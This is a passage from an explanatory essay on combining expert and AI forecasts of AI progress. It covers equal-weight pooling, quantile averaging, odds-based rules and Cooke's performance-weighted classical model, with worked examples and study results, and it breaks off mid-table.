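The drawback of a pack is that its mistakes and omissions affect every reviewer at once, as LEAP's 2% figure may have done. Reviewers might catch such mistakes. Murray and colleagues tested this by sending a cybersecurity expert 12 probability estimates with reasons, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. But this was one person working in his own field, and an accidental error by a factor of two may be harder to spot than a planted one.

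Other people's forecasts are the riskiest thing to put in a pack, because a reviewer can simply copy them. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for each of its market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it by more than luck could explain. Most of them would therefore have done better by copying the price, but if all five reviewers on a panel copied it, their average would add no information to it. A pack should contain measurements and definitions but no forecasts.

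Experiments on contact between reviewers have had mixed results. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich answered six factual questions, on subjects such as Swiss geography and crime. They answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw the others' average, some saw every individual answer, and some saw nothing. Among students who saw other answers, estimates converged and confidence rose, but the collective estimate did not improve. Farrell (2011) pointed out in a published reply that the individual students did become more accurate on average. That improvement doesn't help someone who planned to average all the answers, though it does help someone who will consult only one student.

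The best evidence for letting people discuss their answers comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018). At an event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people working alone answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then talked in groups of five, agreed on group answers to some of the questions, and answered alone again. The average of four groups' answers, from 20 people in total, was more accurate than the average of the thousands of original answers.

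One likely reason for the difference is that the students in Zurich saw only numbers, while the people in Buenos Aires could hear reasons and reject bad ones. The Buenos Aires groups also did not talk to each other, so a mistake in one group could not spread to the rest. An organiser with 20 reviewers could copy this by running four separate discussions. However, both experiments used questions with known answers, and someone in a group might have known roughly how tall the tower is. A confident speaker is harder to check when the question is what AI will do in 2030, because nobody knows the answer. I expect discussion to help most with misread questions and missed facts, and least with the forecast itself.

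The average also depends on who talks to whom before reporting. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2026) models forecasters who see some of their colleagues' estimates and average them with their own before reporting. In the earlier example, reviewers A to E gave probabilities of 70%, 55%, 30%, 15% and 60%, which averaged 46%. If the other four each compare notes with D, the sceptic, but not with one another, D averages all five estimates and reports 46%. Each of the others moves halfway to D's original 15%, so A, for example, reports 42.5%. The new average is 37%. If everyone had consulted A instead, it would have been 53%. In both cases the organiser still gives each report a weight of one fifth, but the central person's original opinion counts for 44% of the result and each of the others for 14%.

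Fernandes shows that this kind of hub distorts the average most in sparsely connected groups, and that contact distorts it least when everyone has the same number of contacts. *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found a similar pattern in an online experiment with 1,360 people. When influence was spread evenly, group estimates became more accurate, partly because people who were close to the truth changed their answers less. When one person was at the centre, the group tended to follow that person, whether he or she was right or wrong. An organiser who allows discussion should therefore reveal all the first answers at once, instead of letting the most senior person begin.

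### Setting up the panel

Five to twelve reviewers is a reasonable size for most panels. The Delft panels averaged about 12 experts. If each reviewer typically missed by 12 months and their errors were unrelated, the average of five forecasts would typically miss by about 5.4 months, the average of ten by 3.8 and the average of twenty by 2.7. Each doubling therefore reduces the error by less than the one before. Adding weak reviewers can even make the combined forecast worse. Wilson reports that in the summer FutureEval contest, the ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

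The organiser should start a fresh session for each AI reviewer, containing no other reviewer's answer, and record the model's name and version, the prompt and any search tools. Human reviewers should state whether they used an AI model and, if so, which one.

Every reviewer should write a few sentences of reasons for each answer. LEAP's experts averaged 92 words. The organiser can then see who has misread a question and privately ask that person to look again, without revealing anyone else's forecast. This fixes some of the mistakes that discussion would fix, without making the answers more alike. Karger and colleagues similarly invited participants to correct numbers that contradicted each other, such as scenario probabilities that did not add up to 100%, and the corrections changed the overall results only slightly.

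Reviewers should also list the reports, datasets, forecasts and AI models that influenced them most, so that the organiser can later trace shared sources. They should do this when they answer, because few people can reconstruct their reading a month afterwards.

If the panel will discuss the questions, each reviewer should first submit a complete private answer, which the organiser should date and keep unchanged. Suppose reviewers A to E meet, and their probabilities move to 50%, 48%, 45%, 42% and 50%. The average rises only from 46% to 47%, but the gap between the highest and lowest answers shrinks from 55 percentage points to 8. Someone who sees only the second set will think the experts nearly agree. The organiser should publish both sets, along with any new fact or argument that changed the reviewers' minds.

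## Averaging the distributions with equal weights

Once all the private answers are in, the organiser combines them with this formula:

F(x) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(x)

Here x is a date, n is the number of reviewers, Fᵢ(x) is the probability that reviewer i gives to the event happening by date x, and Σ means "add up over all the reviewers". For each date, the organiser takes the mean of the reviewers' probabilities that the event will have happened by then. For reviewers A to E, F is 46% at the end of 2028, as in the earlier example. If some reviewers give some probability to the event never happening, F levels off below 100%.

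An equal-weight average gives the same probabilities as picking a reviewer at random and then drawing a date from that reviewer's distribution. An organiser who uses it is therefore treating the distributions as competing accounts of the future, one of which is right, with no way to tell which. That is reasonable when the reviewers hold different theories of AI progress, but less so when each has evidence that the others lack.

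### When the answers are quantiles

Averaging takes a minute with answer boxes but needs more steps with quantiles. Suppose three reviewers give their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, the ones LEAP usually collects. Each date below means the start of that year.

| Reviewer | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Q | 2028 | 2031 | 2036 |
| R | 2030 | 2034 | 2042 |

1. The organiser draws a curve through each reviewer's three points. The simplest method is to join them with straight lines. R's probability then climbs from 25% to 50% over the four years from 2030 to 2034, and stands at about 31% at the start of 2031.
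2. The organiser chooses the tails, which are the parts of each curve before the 25% date and after the 75% date. Here every curve starts from 0% at the start of 2027, and each reviewer's last 25% is spread evenly over the ten years after the 75% date.
3. The organiser averages the curves at each date. At the start of 2030 they stand at 62.5%, 41.7% and 25%, which average 43%. A year later they stand at 75%, 50% and 31%, which average 52%.
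4. The organiser reads the new quantiles off the averaged curve. It crosses 50% about three quarters of the way between those two dates, in October 2030.

The second step is the most doubtful, because half of each reviewer's probability lies in the tails and the reviewers gave no information about how it is spread there. If the organiser spreads the last 25% over 40 years instead of ten, the median doesn't change, but the dates in the upper tail become much later.

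| The average reaches | With ten-year tails | With 40-year tails |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | May 2028 | May 2028 |
| 50% | October 2030 | October 2030 |
| 75% | October 2036 | July 2039 |
| 90% | January 2043 | May 2060 |

A 90% date calculated from answers like these mostly reflects the organiser's guess about the tails. Asking reviewers for their 5% and 95% dates, and separately for the probability of "never", removes most of the guesswork. The organiser should set the rule for the remaining guesses when freezing the questions.

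Murphy and colleagues use smooth curves for LEAP instead of straight lines. They fit a beta distribution when an outcome has both a lowest and a highest possible value, as a percentage does, and a gamma distribution when it has only one limit, searching by computer for the curve whose quantiles come closest to the reviewer's. They then mix the curves and draw random samples from the mixture to find its quantiles, and they warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails. Each of LEAP's four categories of expert counts for a quarter of the total, however many people answered, so individual forecasts are not weighted equally.

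Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, mentions another common approach, picking the distribution that adds the least information to the stated quantiles. If the organiser starts by treating all dates in some range as equally likely, this is the same as drawing straight lines.

### Why the average is wider than most of its parts

The variance of a distribution is the average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The variance of an equal-weight average has two parts that the organiser can calculate separately.

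Suppose reviewer i's distribution has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and the mean of all the reviewers' means is m. Any date T drawn from that reviewer's distribution lies at a distance from m of

T − m = (T − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − m)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the reviewer's distribution gives σᵢ² + (μᵢ − m)². The cross term disappears because T is above μᵢ as much as below it on average. Taking the mean over all the reviewers then gives

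variance of the average = mean of the σᵢ² + mean of the (μᵢ − m)²

The variance of the averaged distribution is the mean of the reviewers' own variances, which measures how unsure each reviewer is, plus the variance of their means, which measures how much they disagree.

Suppose two reviewers give normal distributions, one centred on 2028 and the other on 2034, each with a standard deviation of one year. The averaged distribution has a mean of 2031. Its variance is 1 + 9 = 10, where the 1 is the variance of each reviewer's distribution and the 9 is the square of the three years between each reviewer's mean and 2031. Nine tenths of the variance therefore comes from the reviewers' disagreement, and the standard deviation is about 3.2 years.

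The averaged distribution has two humps, and its mean, 2031, falls in the gap between them. It puts 0.6% on the 12 months centred on 2031, because each reviewer thinks that period is very unlikely. A reader who sees only "2031, give or take 3.2 years" will probably picture a single hump that peaks in 2031. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation would put about 13% on the same 12 months.

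When reviewers split into two groups, the median of the averaged distribution falls between them, and one reviewer can move it by several years. With three reviewers centred on 2028 and two on 2034, the median is about 2029. If one of the three switches to 2034, the median jumps to about 2033, while the mean moves only from 2030.4 to 2031.6.

The same standard deviation of 3.2 years could come from two reviewers who nearly agree. If they are centred on 2030 and 2032, each with a standard deviation of three years, the variance is again 9 + 1 = 10, but now nine tenths of it comes from the reviewers' own uncertainty. The organiser should therefore publish both parts of the variance, which Murphy and colleagues also calculate for LEAP. A distribution with any probability on "never" has no mean date, so the organiser can calculate the split for dates before a limit such as 2100 and report the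 remaining probability separately.

The spread can also change when nobody has changed their mind. If the reviewer whose forecast is centred on 2034 misses the next wave, the standard deviation falls from 3.2 years to one, and the panel appears much more certain. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) examines this problem in surveys of inflation forecasters, where organisers commonly drop anyone who is missing and divide that person's weight among the rest. Reusing a missing forecaster's last answer can also create artificial changes. The simplest precaution is to compare only the people who answered both waves, as FRI did for LEAP.

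### Averaging dates instead of probabilities

An organiser can also average the reviewers' quantiles, taking the mean of everyone's 5% dates, the mean of their 50% dates, and so on. This doesn't require fitting curves or making assumptions about the tails, which partly explains why the method is popular. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined forecasts of the pandemic, adopted it.

The reviewers' forecasts centred on 2028 and 2034 have 5% dates of about 2026.4 and 2032.4, which average 2029.4. Their 95% dates, 2029.6 and 2035.6, average 2032.6. Averaging every quantile this way produces a bell curve centred on 2031 with a standard deviation of one year. This curve gives 90% probability to the period between 2029.4 and 2032.6, to which each reviewer gave about 9%.

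Cooke points out that the width of the quantile average does not depend on how far apart the reviewers are. If the second reviewer moved from 2034 to 2050, the quantile average would be centred on 2039 and would still have a standard deviation of one year, while the equal-weight average would have a standard deviation of 11 years. Cooke proves that the mean of the reviewers' variances is an upper bound on the variance of a quantile average and a lower bound on the variance of an equal-weight average.

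Averaging dates is reasonable when all the reviewers share one picture of AI progress and each misplaces it by a year or two through small mistakes. The differences between them are then noise, which should cancel instead of widening the forecast, and averaging dates does cancel it. But this reasoning fails for the reviewers at 2028 and 2034. Whatever the true date is, at least one of them will have missed by three years or more, which is three standard deviations. A calibrated reviewer with bell-shaped uncertainty misses by that much about three times in a thousand. A gap this wide is strong evidence that at least one reviewer's range is too narrow, and an average of the two narrow ranges will be too narrow as well.

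When the reviewers' forecasts overlap heavily, the organiser's choice between the two rules makes little difference. For the pair centred on 2030 and 2032, the quantile average has a standard deviation of 3 years, compared with 3.2 years under the other rule.

Cooke tested both rules on 49 expert panels run since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 questions whose answers later became known. For each panel, Cooke checked whether the true values fell outside the combined ranges too often for chance to be a plausible explanation. At the usual 5% threshold, 28 of the 49 quantile averages failed, compared with two of the equal-weight averages. Fifteen of the quantile averages failed even at a threshold of 0.1%.

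The quantile averages concentrated their probability much more, which made them about twice as informative on Cooke's measure. When Cooke multiplied accuracy by informativeness, the two rules scored almost the same, with 0.14 for quantile averages and 0.15 for equal-weight averages. Cooke is not a neutral judge, because he developed performance weights, a rival to both rules, but the difference in failures is too large for that to explain. The equal-weight average is safer for a panel on AI, where a range that is too narrow could leave people unprepared.

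Averaging quantiles suits interpolation, which Cooke distinguishes from combining opinions. If one reviewer expects an AI system to reach some milestone around 2028 with a large budget and around 2034 with a small one, 2031 is a sensible guess for a budget in between. If two reviewers instead give those dates for the same budget, they disagree about a single case, and there is no intermediate budget to estimate for.

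### Medians and odds

The median of the reviewers' medians is the easiest summary to calculate. Reviewers A to E have medians in spring 2028, November 2028, October 2029, some time after 2030, and September 2028. The middle one is B's, in November 2028, about four months before the median of the averaged distribution. This method doesn't need an exact date from D, and a reviewer who typed 2300 by mistake would do no harm.

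The median is insensitive to a minority for the same reason. D could move all of the 55% in the last box to "never", and the result would still be November 2028. An organiser who relies on the median assumes that the outlier is more likely to be confused than to know something the others don't. The median is also unstable when a panel splits into two camps. If three reviewers have medians of 2028 and two have medians of 2034, the median of medians is 2028, but it becomes 2034 if one of the three switches to the later date.

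When the organiser takes the median of each answer box separately, the results may not add up to 100%. For reviewers A to E, the medians of the five boxes are 20%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 15%, which add up to only 95%. The organiser can avoid this by taking the median of the cumulative probabilities at the end of each year. In this example that reproduces B's row exactly, because B is in the middle every time. The other four reviewers affect the result only by which side of B they are on.

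The geometric mean of odds is popular among forecasters who work with yes-or-no questions. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a probability of 80% gives odds of 4 and 20% gives odds of 0.25. The organiser multiplies the reviewers' odds, takes the nth root for n reviewers, and converts the result back to a probability. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends this rule as the default and cites two large comparisons in which it was more accurate than both the mean and the median of the probabilities.

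The geometric rule and the plain mean give similar results unless an expert's forecast is close to 0% or 100%.

| Five reviewers' answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 55%, 30%, 15%, 60% | 46% | 55% | 44% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 0.01% | 8% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 50% | 10.8% | 1% | 2.5% |

In the second row, one very confident sceptic cuts the geometric result to about a quarter of what the other four said. That is right if the sceptic has seen decisive evidence, but badly wrong if the sceptic only meant "very unlikely". A single answer of 0% would force the result to 0%, whatever the others said. The extinction survey described earlier found that people's answers about rare catastrophes can vary by orders of magnitude with the answer format, so organisers should be wary of a rule that is so sensitive to the difference between 0.01% and 1%. The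 plain mean is instead too sensitive to high answers. In the third row, nearly all of the 10.8% comes from one reviewer.

The geometric rule can also fill the gap between two camps' forecasts. The following result comes from applying it at each date to the reviewers' forecasts centred on 2028 and 2034.

| Rule | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability within six months of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
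| Equal-weight average | 2031 | 3.2 years | 0.6% |
| Quantile average | 2031 | 1 year | 38% |
| Geometric mean of odds at each date | 2031 | 0.5 years | 68% |

Each reviewer gave that 12-month period 0.6%, and only the equal-weight average produces the same figure. But the geometric rule makes more sense when every reviewer has already weighed the rival theories and they still differ only in degree. In that case, nobody has to be simply right or wrong, and combining the strength of their evidence is closer to what the organiser wants.

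### Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them too timid

If two or more calibrated forecasters sometimes give different answers, any weighted average that gives weight to more than one of them is uncalibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting proved this for probabilities in 2010, and *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extended the proof to forecasts of quantities. The average is also underconfident, staying too close to the rate at which such events happen in general.

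For example, two reviewers might forecast a long series of questions, half of which turn out to be "yes". Each reviewer sees a different clue, and each clue points to the right answer 80% of the time, independently of the other. A reviewer puts the probability of "yes" at 80% when their clue points to "yes" and 20% when it points to "no", so both reviewers are perfectly calibrated.

| Reviewers' answers | Share of questions | Average | How often the answer is "yes" |
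|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| One 80%, one 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Both 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

Both clues point to "yes" on 64% of the questions where "yes" is the right answer (0.8 × 0.8) and on 4% of the others (0.2 × 0.2). When both reviewers say 80%, the answer is therefore "yes" in 64 cases out of 68, or 94% of the time. The average of their forecasts is still 80%, as it would be with only one clue, even though the second clue confirmed the first.

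Averaging is still worthwhile. In the example, each reviewer's expected Brier score is 0.16, while the average's is 0.131. Someone who knew how the clues worked would forecast 94%, 50% or 6%, for an expected score of 0.118. Averaging achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement.

The theorem also applies when the reviewers have unequal knowledge. Suppose the second reviewer knows nothing about the questions and always says 50%, which is also calibrated. The average is now 65% on questions where the answer is "yes" 80% of the time. Its Brier score of 0.18 is worse than the first reviewer's.

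Satopää and Ungar explain the result by how much forecasts vary from question to question. A calibrated forecaster with no information gives the base rate every time, and one with more information moves further from it. A forecast that combined everyone's information should therefore vary at least as much as the best-informed forecaster's. Averaging instead makes forecasts vary less, because high and low answers partly cancel.

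The other rules have the same problem. If every reviewer says 90% based on different evidence, the right answer is above 90%, but the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 90%.

But if both reviewers in the example had seen the same clue, they would always have agreed, and their average of 80% would have been right. The organiser sees two answers of 80% in either case. The event's true chance could be 80% or 94%, depending on how much evidence the reviewers share, and the organiser cannot tell which from the answers alone.

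Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) tested for this difference in real judgments in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*. They predicted that averaging estimates from people with different information would separate true statements from false ones much better but make the averages underconfident, while averaging estimates from people with the same information would mostly remove random error. Part of their evidence came from 60 Swedish students who had answered 120 questions, such as which of two capitals is further north. The predictions held even though real judges never meet the theory's conditions exactly, and averaging two to six judges was enough to improve the estimates substantially.

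Ariely and colleagues also note that most studies find individual people overconfident. The theorem therefore matters less in practice. If reviewers say 90% when they should say 80%, averaging can remove some of their excess confidence, and the result may happen to be roughly calibrated.

The same problem affects whole distributions. McAndrew and colleagues report that averaging calibrated distributions always produces one that is too wide. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes a repair called the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the averaged probabilities through a curve with two adjustable settings. With both at 1 the curve changes nothing, and with both at 3 it turns 80% into 94%, which happens to be almost exactly the correction the two-clue example needs. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), statisticians estimate the settings from past forecasts with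 known outcomes. A new panel on AI in 2030 has no such record, and extremizing its average by guesswork would make it worse if the reviewers had all seen the same clue.

### A panel in two camps

A panel run by the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, shows how an average can be a value that no forecaster gave. The funder Macroscopic Ventures asked the panel how likely it was that deliberate pacing, meaning a decision to slow AI development, would delay "TED-AI" by at least one, six, 12 or 24 months. TED-AI means AI systems at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Oscar summarised the results in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* on 8 December 2026. The 19% in the title is the estimated chance that deliberate pacing of any kind would cause a delay of a year or more.

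One question was about the probability of a delay of at least a month caused by US government rules. Four forecasters put it between 25% and 30%, and four put it between 55% and 70%.

Oscar calls the panel's forecasts "pooled" without naming the rule, and the two ranges don't give enough information to identify it. If the ends of each range were actual answers, the mean lies between 42.5% and 47.5%, the median is 42.5%, and the geometric mean of odds lies between about 42% and 47%. All of these fall in the gap between the two camps' ranges.

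The median depends more than the mean on whether any one panel member takes part. It would be 30% without one member of the higher camp and 55% without one member of the lower camp. The mean would move by no more than four percentage points in either case, which is a good reason to prefer it for a divided panel.

A figure of about 45% still gives fair odds for a bet if nobody can tell which camp is right, but it misrepresents what the forecasters think. When forecasters disagree about a date, the averaged distribution becomes wider. On a yes-or-no question the average is a single number, and eight forecasters who all said 45% would have produced the same one. Readers can see the split only if the organiser publishes the individual answers.

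The reasons behind a split can be more useful than the average. The lower group tended to expect TED-AI soonest, which would leave a government less time to act. The two groups may therefore agree about how governments behave but disagree about how fast AI is moving. If so, a reader with a firm view on timelines would do better to use the matching group's figure than 45%. The forecasters also gave chances between 17% and 80% that a delay that had already lasted one year would stretch to two. Much of that gap came from different views on how quickly China would catch up and whether the two countries would reach a deal.

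Averaging each question separately loses the links between answers. Oscar added the panel's pooled forecast of delay from any deliberate pacing to timelines from the AI Futures Project, which made the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later. Oscar says the calculation treats pacing as equally likely on every timeline, but expects longer timelines to give governments more time to pass strong laws.

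Suppose one camp expects TED-AI in 2028 with a 27% chance of delay, and the other expects it in 2032 with a 63% chance. Averaging the delays first applies a 45% chance of delay to the 2028 timeline, although the camp that expects 2028 puts it at 27%. To avoid this, the organiser should ask each forecaster for both a timeline and a delay, and combine each person's two answers before averaging across the panel.

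## Deciding whether equal weights are justified

An equal-weight average gives the best forecaster on a panel as much influence as the worst. The organiser could instead give more weight to forecasters with better records, but this helps only if the organiser can tell which forecasters are better.

### The case for equal weights

With equal weights, the organiser has no weights to estimate and cannot favour a forecast after seeing it. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, reports that the simple average of single-number forecasts often beats more complicated weighted combinations.

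Suppose a panel has two forecasters, X and Y. X's dates typically miss by 6 months and Y's by 12, their errors are unrelated, and neither tends to be early or late. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) gives ideal weights for this situation that are inversely proportional to the square of each person's typical error, so X gets 80% and Y gets 20%.

| Weights | Typical miss if the organiser favours X | Typical miss if the organiser favours Y | How often the organiser must pick the right person to beat equal weights |
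|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 6.7 months | 6.7 months | |
| 60% and 40% | 6.0 months | 7.6 months | 58% of the time |
| 80% and 20% | 5.4 months | 9.7 months | 75% of the time |

The last column compares average squared errors. If the organiser favours whoever came closer on one past question, and errors follow a bell curve, the favourite will be X about 70% of the time. At that rate, the mild weights beat equal weights but the "ideal" ones don't. With three past questions, the rate rises to 86% and both sets of weights beat equal ones. When reviewers are closer in skill than X and Y, the organiser needs a longer record to tell them apart.

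### How Cooke's classical model sets the weights

The case against equal weights is that experts differ greatly in calibration. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined the 49 panels from Cooke's comparison of averaging rules. About three quarters of the experts did so badly that a well-calibrated expert would have less than a 5% chance of doing as badly. Cooke's classical model, the best-known system of performance weights, measures these differences and turns them into weights.

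1. The organiser asks each expert for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles on about ten or more test questions. These come from the expert's own field, and the organiser knows the answers or soon will, but the expert does not. For example, the organisers of a food-safety panel asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200.
2. The organiser counts how many true values fall below the 5% quantile, between the 5% and 50% quantiles, between the 50% and 95% quantiles, and above the 95% quantile. The expected shares, p, are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the observed shares are s and there are N questions, the mismatch is 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ). The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have at least this large a mismatch by luck, which the organiser reads off a standard curve (chi-square with three degrees of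 freedom).
3. The information score measures how narrow the expert's distributions are. For each question it is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the plausible range that lies in interval i. The plausible range covers every expert's quantiles and the true value, plus a margin of typically 10% at each end. The organiser averages this score over the questions.
4. The organiser multiplies the two scores. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product.
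5. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

Suppose three experts answer ten test questions, and the answer to each could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 100. All three give 40 as their median every time and differ only in how sure they are.

| Expert | 5% to 95% range | True values outside it | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
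| K | 20 to 60 | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 85% |
| L | 25 to 55 | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 15% |
| M | 30 to 50 | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0.4% |

In each case, half the misses are too low and half too high. M is overconfident. M's range is half as wide as K's, which doubles M's information score, but M's calibration score is about 460 times lower. With equal weights, M would count for a third of the result.

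According to Cooke, organisers commonly set the cut-off in one of three ways. They can use a fixed value such as 0.05, which would remove M, or set it so low that everyone keeps some weight. They can also try every cut-off and keep the one whose combined forecast scores best on the test questions. The third method often leaves only one or two experts.

In a study of what Asian carp would do to Lake Erie, described in *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*, the best cut-off gave all the weight to one of the 11 experts. Two others had slightly higher products of calibration and information scores, but their calibration scores were lower. Another expert gave narrow ranges and had a calibration score of 0.000002, so this person would have had almost no weight under any cut-off. An organiser who gives one expert all the weight in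 an AI panel is publishing one person's forecast, and should say so.

### Whether performance weights forecast better

In Cooke's tally of 58 expert panels from 2006 to 2021, performance weights scored higher than equal weights on calibration multiplied by information in 53 panels. This is weak evidence for performance weights, because the analysts tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them.

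A fairer test sets the performance weights on some of the test questions and compares them with equal weights on the rest. Clemen (2008, *Comment on Cooke's classical method*) held back one question at a time on 14 panels, and performance weights did better than equal weights on nine. Cooke (2008, *Response to discussants*) split the questions in half instead and got a better result for performance weights. Later researchers, including Eggstaff and colleagues and Colson and Cooke (2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*), used more panels.

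| Test | Questions held back | Wins for performance weights | Chance of at least this many wins if the methods were equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | One at a time | 9 of 14 | 21% |
| Cooke, 2008 | Half | 20 of 26 | 0.1% |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2013 | Every possible split | 45 of 62 | 0.03% |
| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | A fifth | 26 of 33 | 0.1% |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2020 | A fifth | 42 of 49 | 0.00002% |

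The rows overlap because the researchers reused many of the same panels. Lin and Cheng applied Clemen's method to larger samples in two studies. They found a significant advantage with 28 panels in the first study and no significant advantage with 40 in the second.

Colson and Cooke argue that Clemen's method is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says that a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts fit the tosses equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining nine tosses are four times as likely under the first expert's forecast as under the second's. The combined forecast then gives the missing tail a 32% chance. A removed head also gets a 32% chance, so the forecast for each removed toss is worse than the 50% forecast based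 on all ten.

They are right about the bias, but their example also shows how much one question can change the weights. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of holding back three questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them had weights that ranged from 0% to 100%.

The wins for performance weights also depend on how forecasts are scored. On the held-out questions, performance weights had an average calibration score of 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights (a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5). Performance weights won because their distributions were narrower, which is a poor reason to switch for an organiser who mainly worries that the range will be too narrow.

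Clemen also asked whether the model gives experts a reason to answer each question honestly. Cooke replied with the objection to scoring rules described in the first section, this time with two imaginary weather forecasters who each use ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second is badly calibrated, because it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above, but has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17. Cooke considers this a fault in such scores, but anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should prefer the second forecaster. Which score to use depends on whether readers will use the probabilities without adjusting them.

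Performance weights would be pointless if experts' scores differed only by luck. To test whether they do, Cooke and colleagues randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. This mixes the answers of skilled and unskilled experts, so any remaining differences are luck. On 42 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average calibration score was above the middle of the scrambled results. Luck alone would put about half of the panels above it. The researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences on about a fifth of panels.

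In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Is every expert equal?*, Harkema (2022) repeated the exercise on 50 panels, comparing the best real expert with the best scrambled one. The real expert usually did better on science panels (18 of 21), but the results for health (11 of 15) and policy (9 of 14) could have been due to chance. The best expert stood out most on panels that also had a very poor one. Harkema suggests that performance weights may work mainly by reducing the influence of the worst experts.

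Most of the favourable tests come from Cooke and his collaborators, but the data are public. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2015) complained that two other critics, Bolger and Rowe, had not used the data when they evaluated the model.

### Single numbers and fat-tailed errors

The method of combining experts' answers can matter much more than the weights. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, shows that the errors of experts' single-number forecasts are "fat-tailed", meaning that enormous misses keep occurring however many forecasts one collects, so the average error may never stabilise. Lobo and Yao (2025), in *Fat Tails in Human Judgment*, tested for the same problem in 73 data sets containing more than 169,000 estimates.

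Suppose five reviewers expect an event in 3, 4, 5, 8 and 300 years. The average is 64 years, which isn't close to any of their forecasts. If each reviewer instead gives a probability distribution around their number, the median of the equal-weight average of those distributions stays near five years, because the reviewer who said 300 contributes only a fifth of the probability. Adding reviewers can make an average of single numbers worse, since any new reviewer might also give an extreme forecast.

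An earlier conference paper, Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, gives average errors for the 49 panels. Averaging the experts' medians produced an average error of 1,472 times the true value. The average error was 3.8 times the true value for the median of the equal-weight distribution and 2.2 times for the median of the performance-weighted one. A few huge errors dominate these averages. On a measure that limits their influence, the equal-weight medians had errors only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted ones. Most of the improvement over averaging medians therefore comes from averaging distributions instead, which doesn't require the experts' track records.

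This is a problem for forecasts of dates, revenue or computing power, where a reviewer can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but not for probabilities on yes-or-no questions, which cannot be wrong by more than 100 percentage points.

### Whether AI forecasters have the necessary records

AI forecasting has few records that could support performance weights. Ten test questions, Cooke's usual number, are enough to detect only large differences between experts. The 2025 survey of 421 forecasters described earlier asked about only seven quantities, and fewer than 40% of respondents gave a usable range for any of them. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened.

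| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
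| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks but badly on revenue and public concern. Their 80% ranges contained the true value 87% of the time on SWE-bench Verified but only 58% of the time on revenue. Someone who weighted the forecasters only by their accuracy on benchmarks would not have learned which of them understood the AI business.

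Epoch AI also split the forecasters by when they expected machines to outperform people at every task. Those who expected it after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was well within chance. Weights based on these results would therefore have given the two groups about equal influence.

The comparison by Todd, mentioned earlier, gives examples for each group over the 18 months to October 2026.

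| Group | Overall record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Much too slow | They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The companies passed $100 billion by July. |
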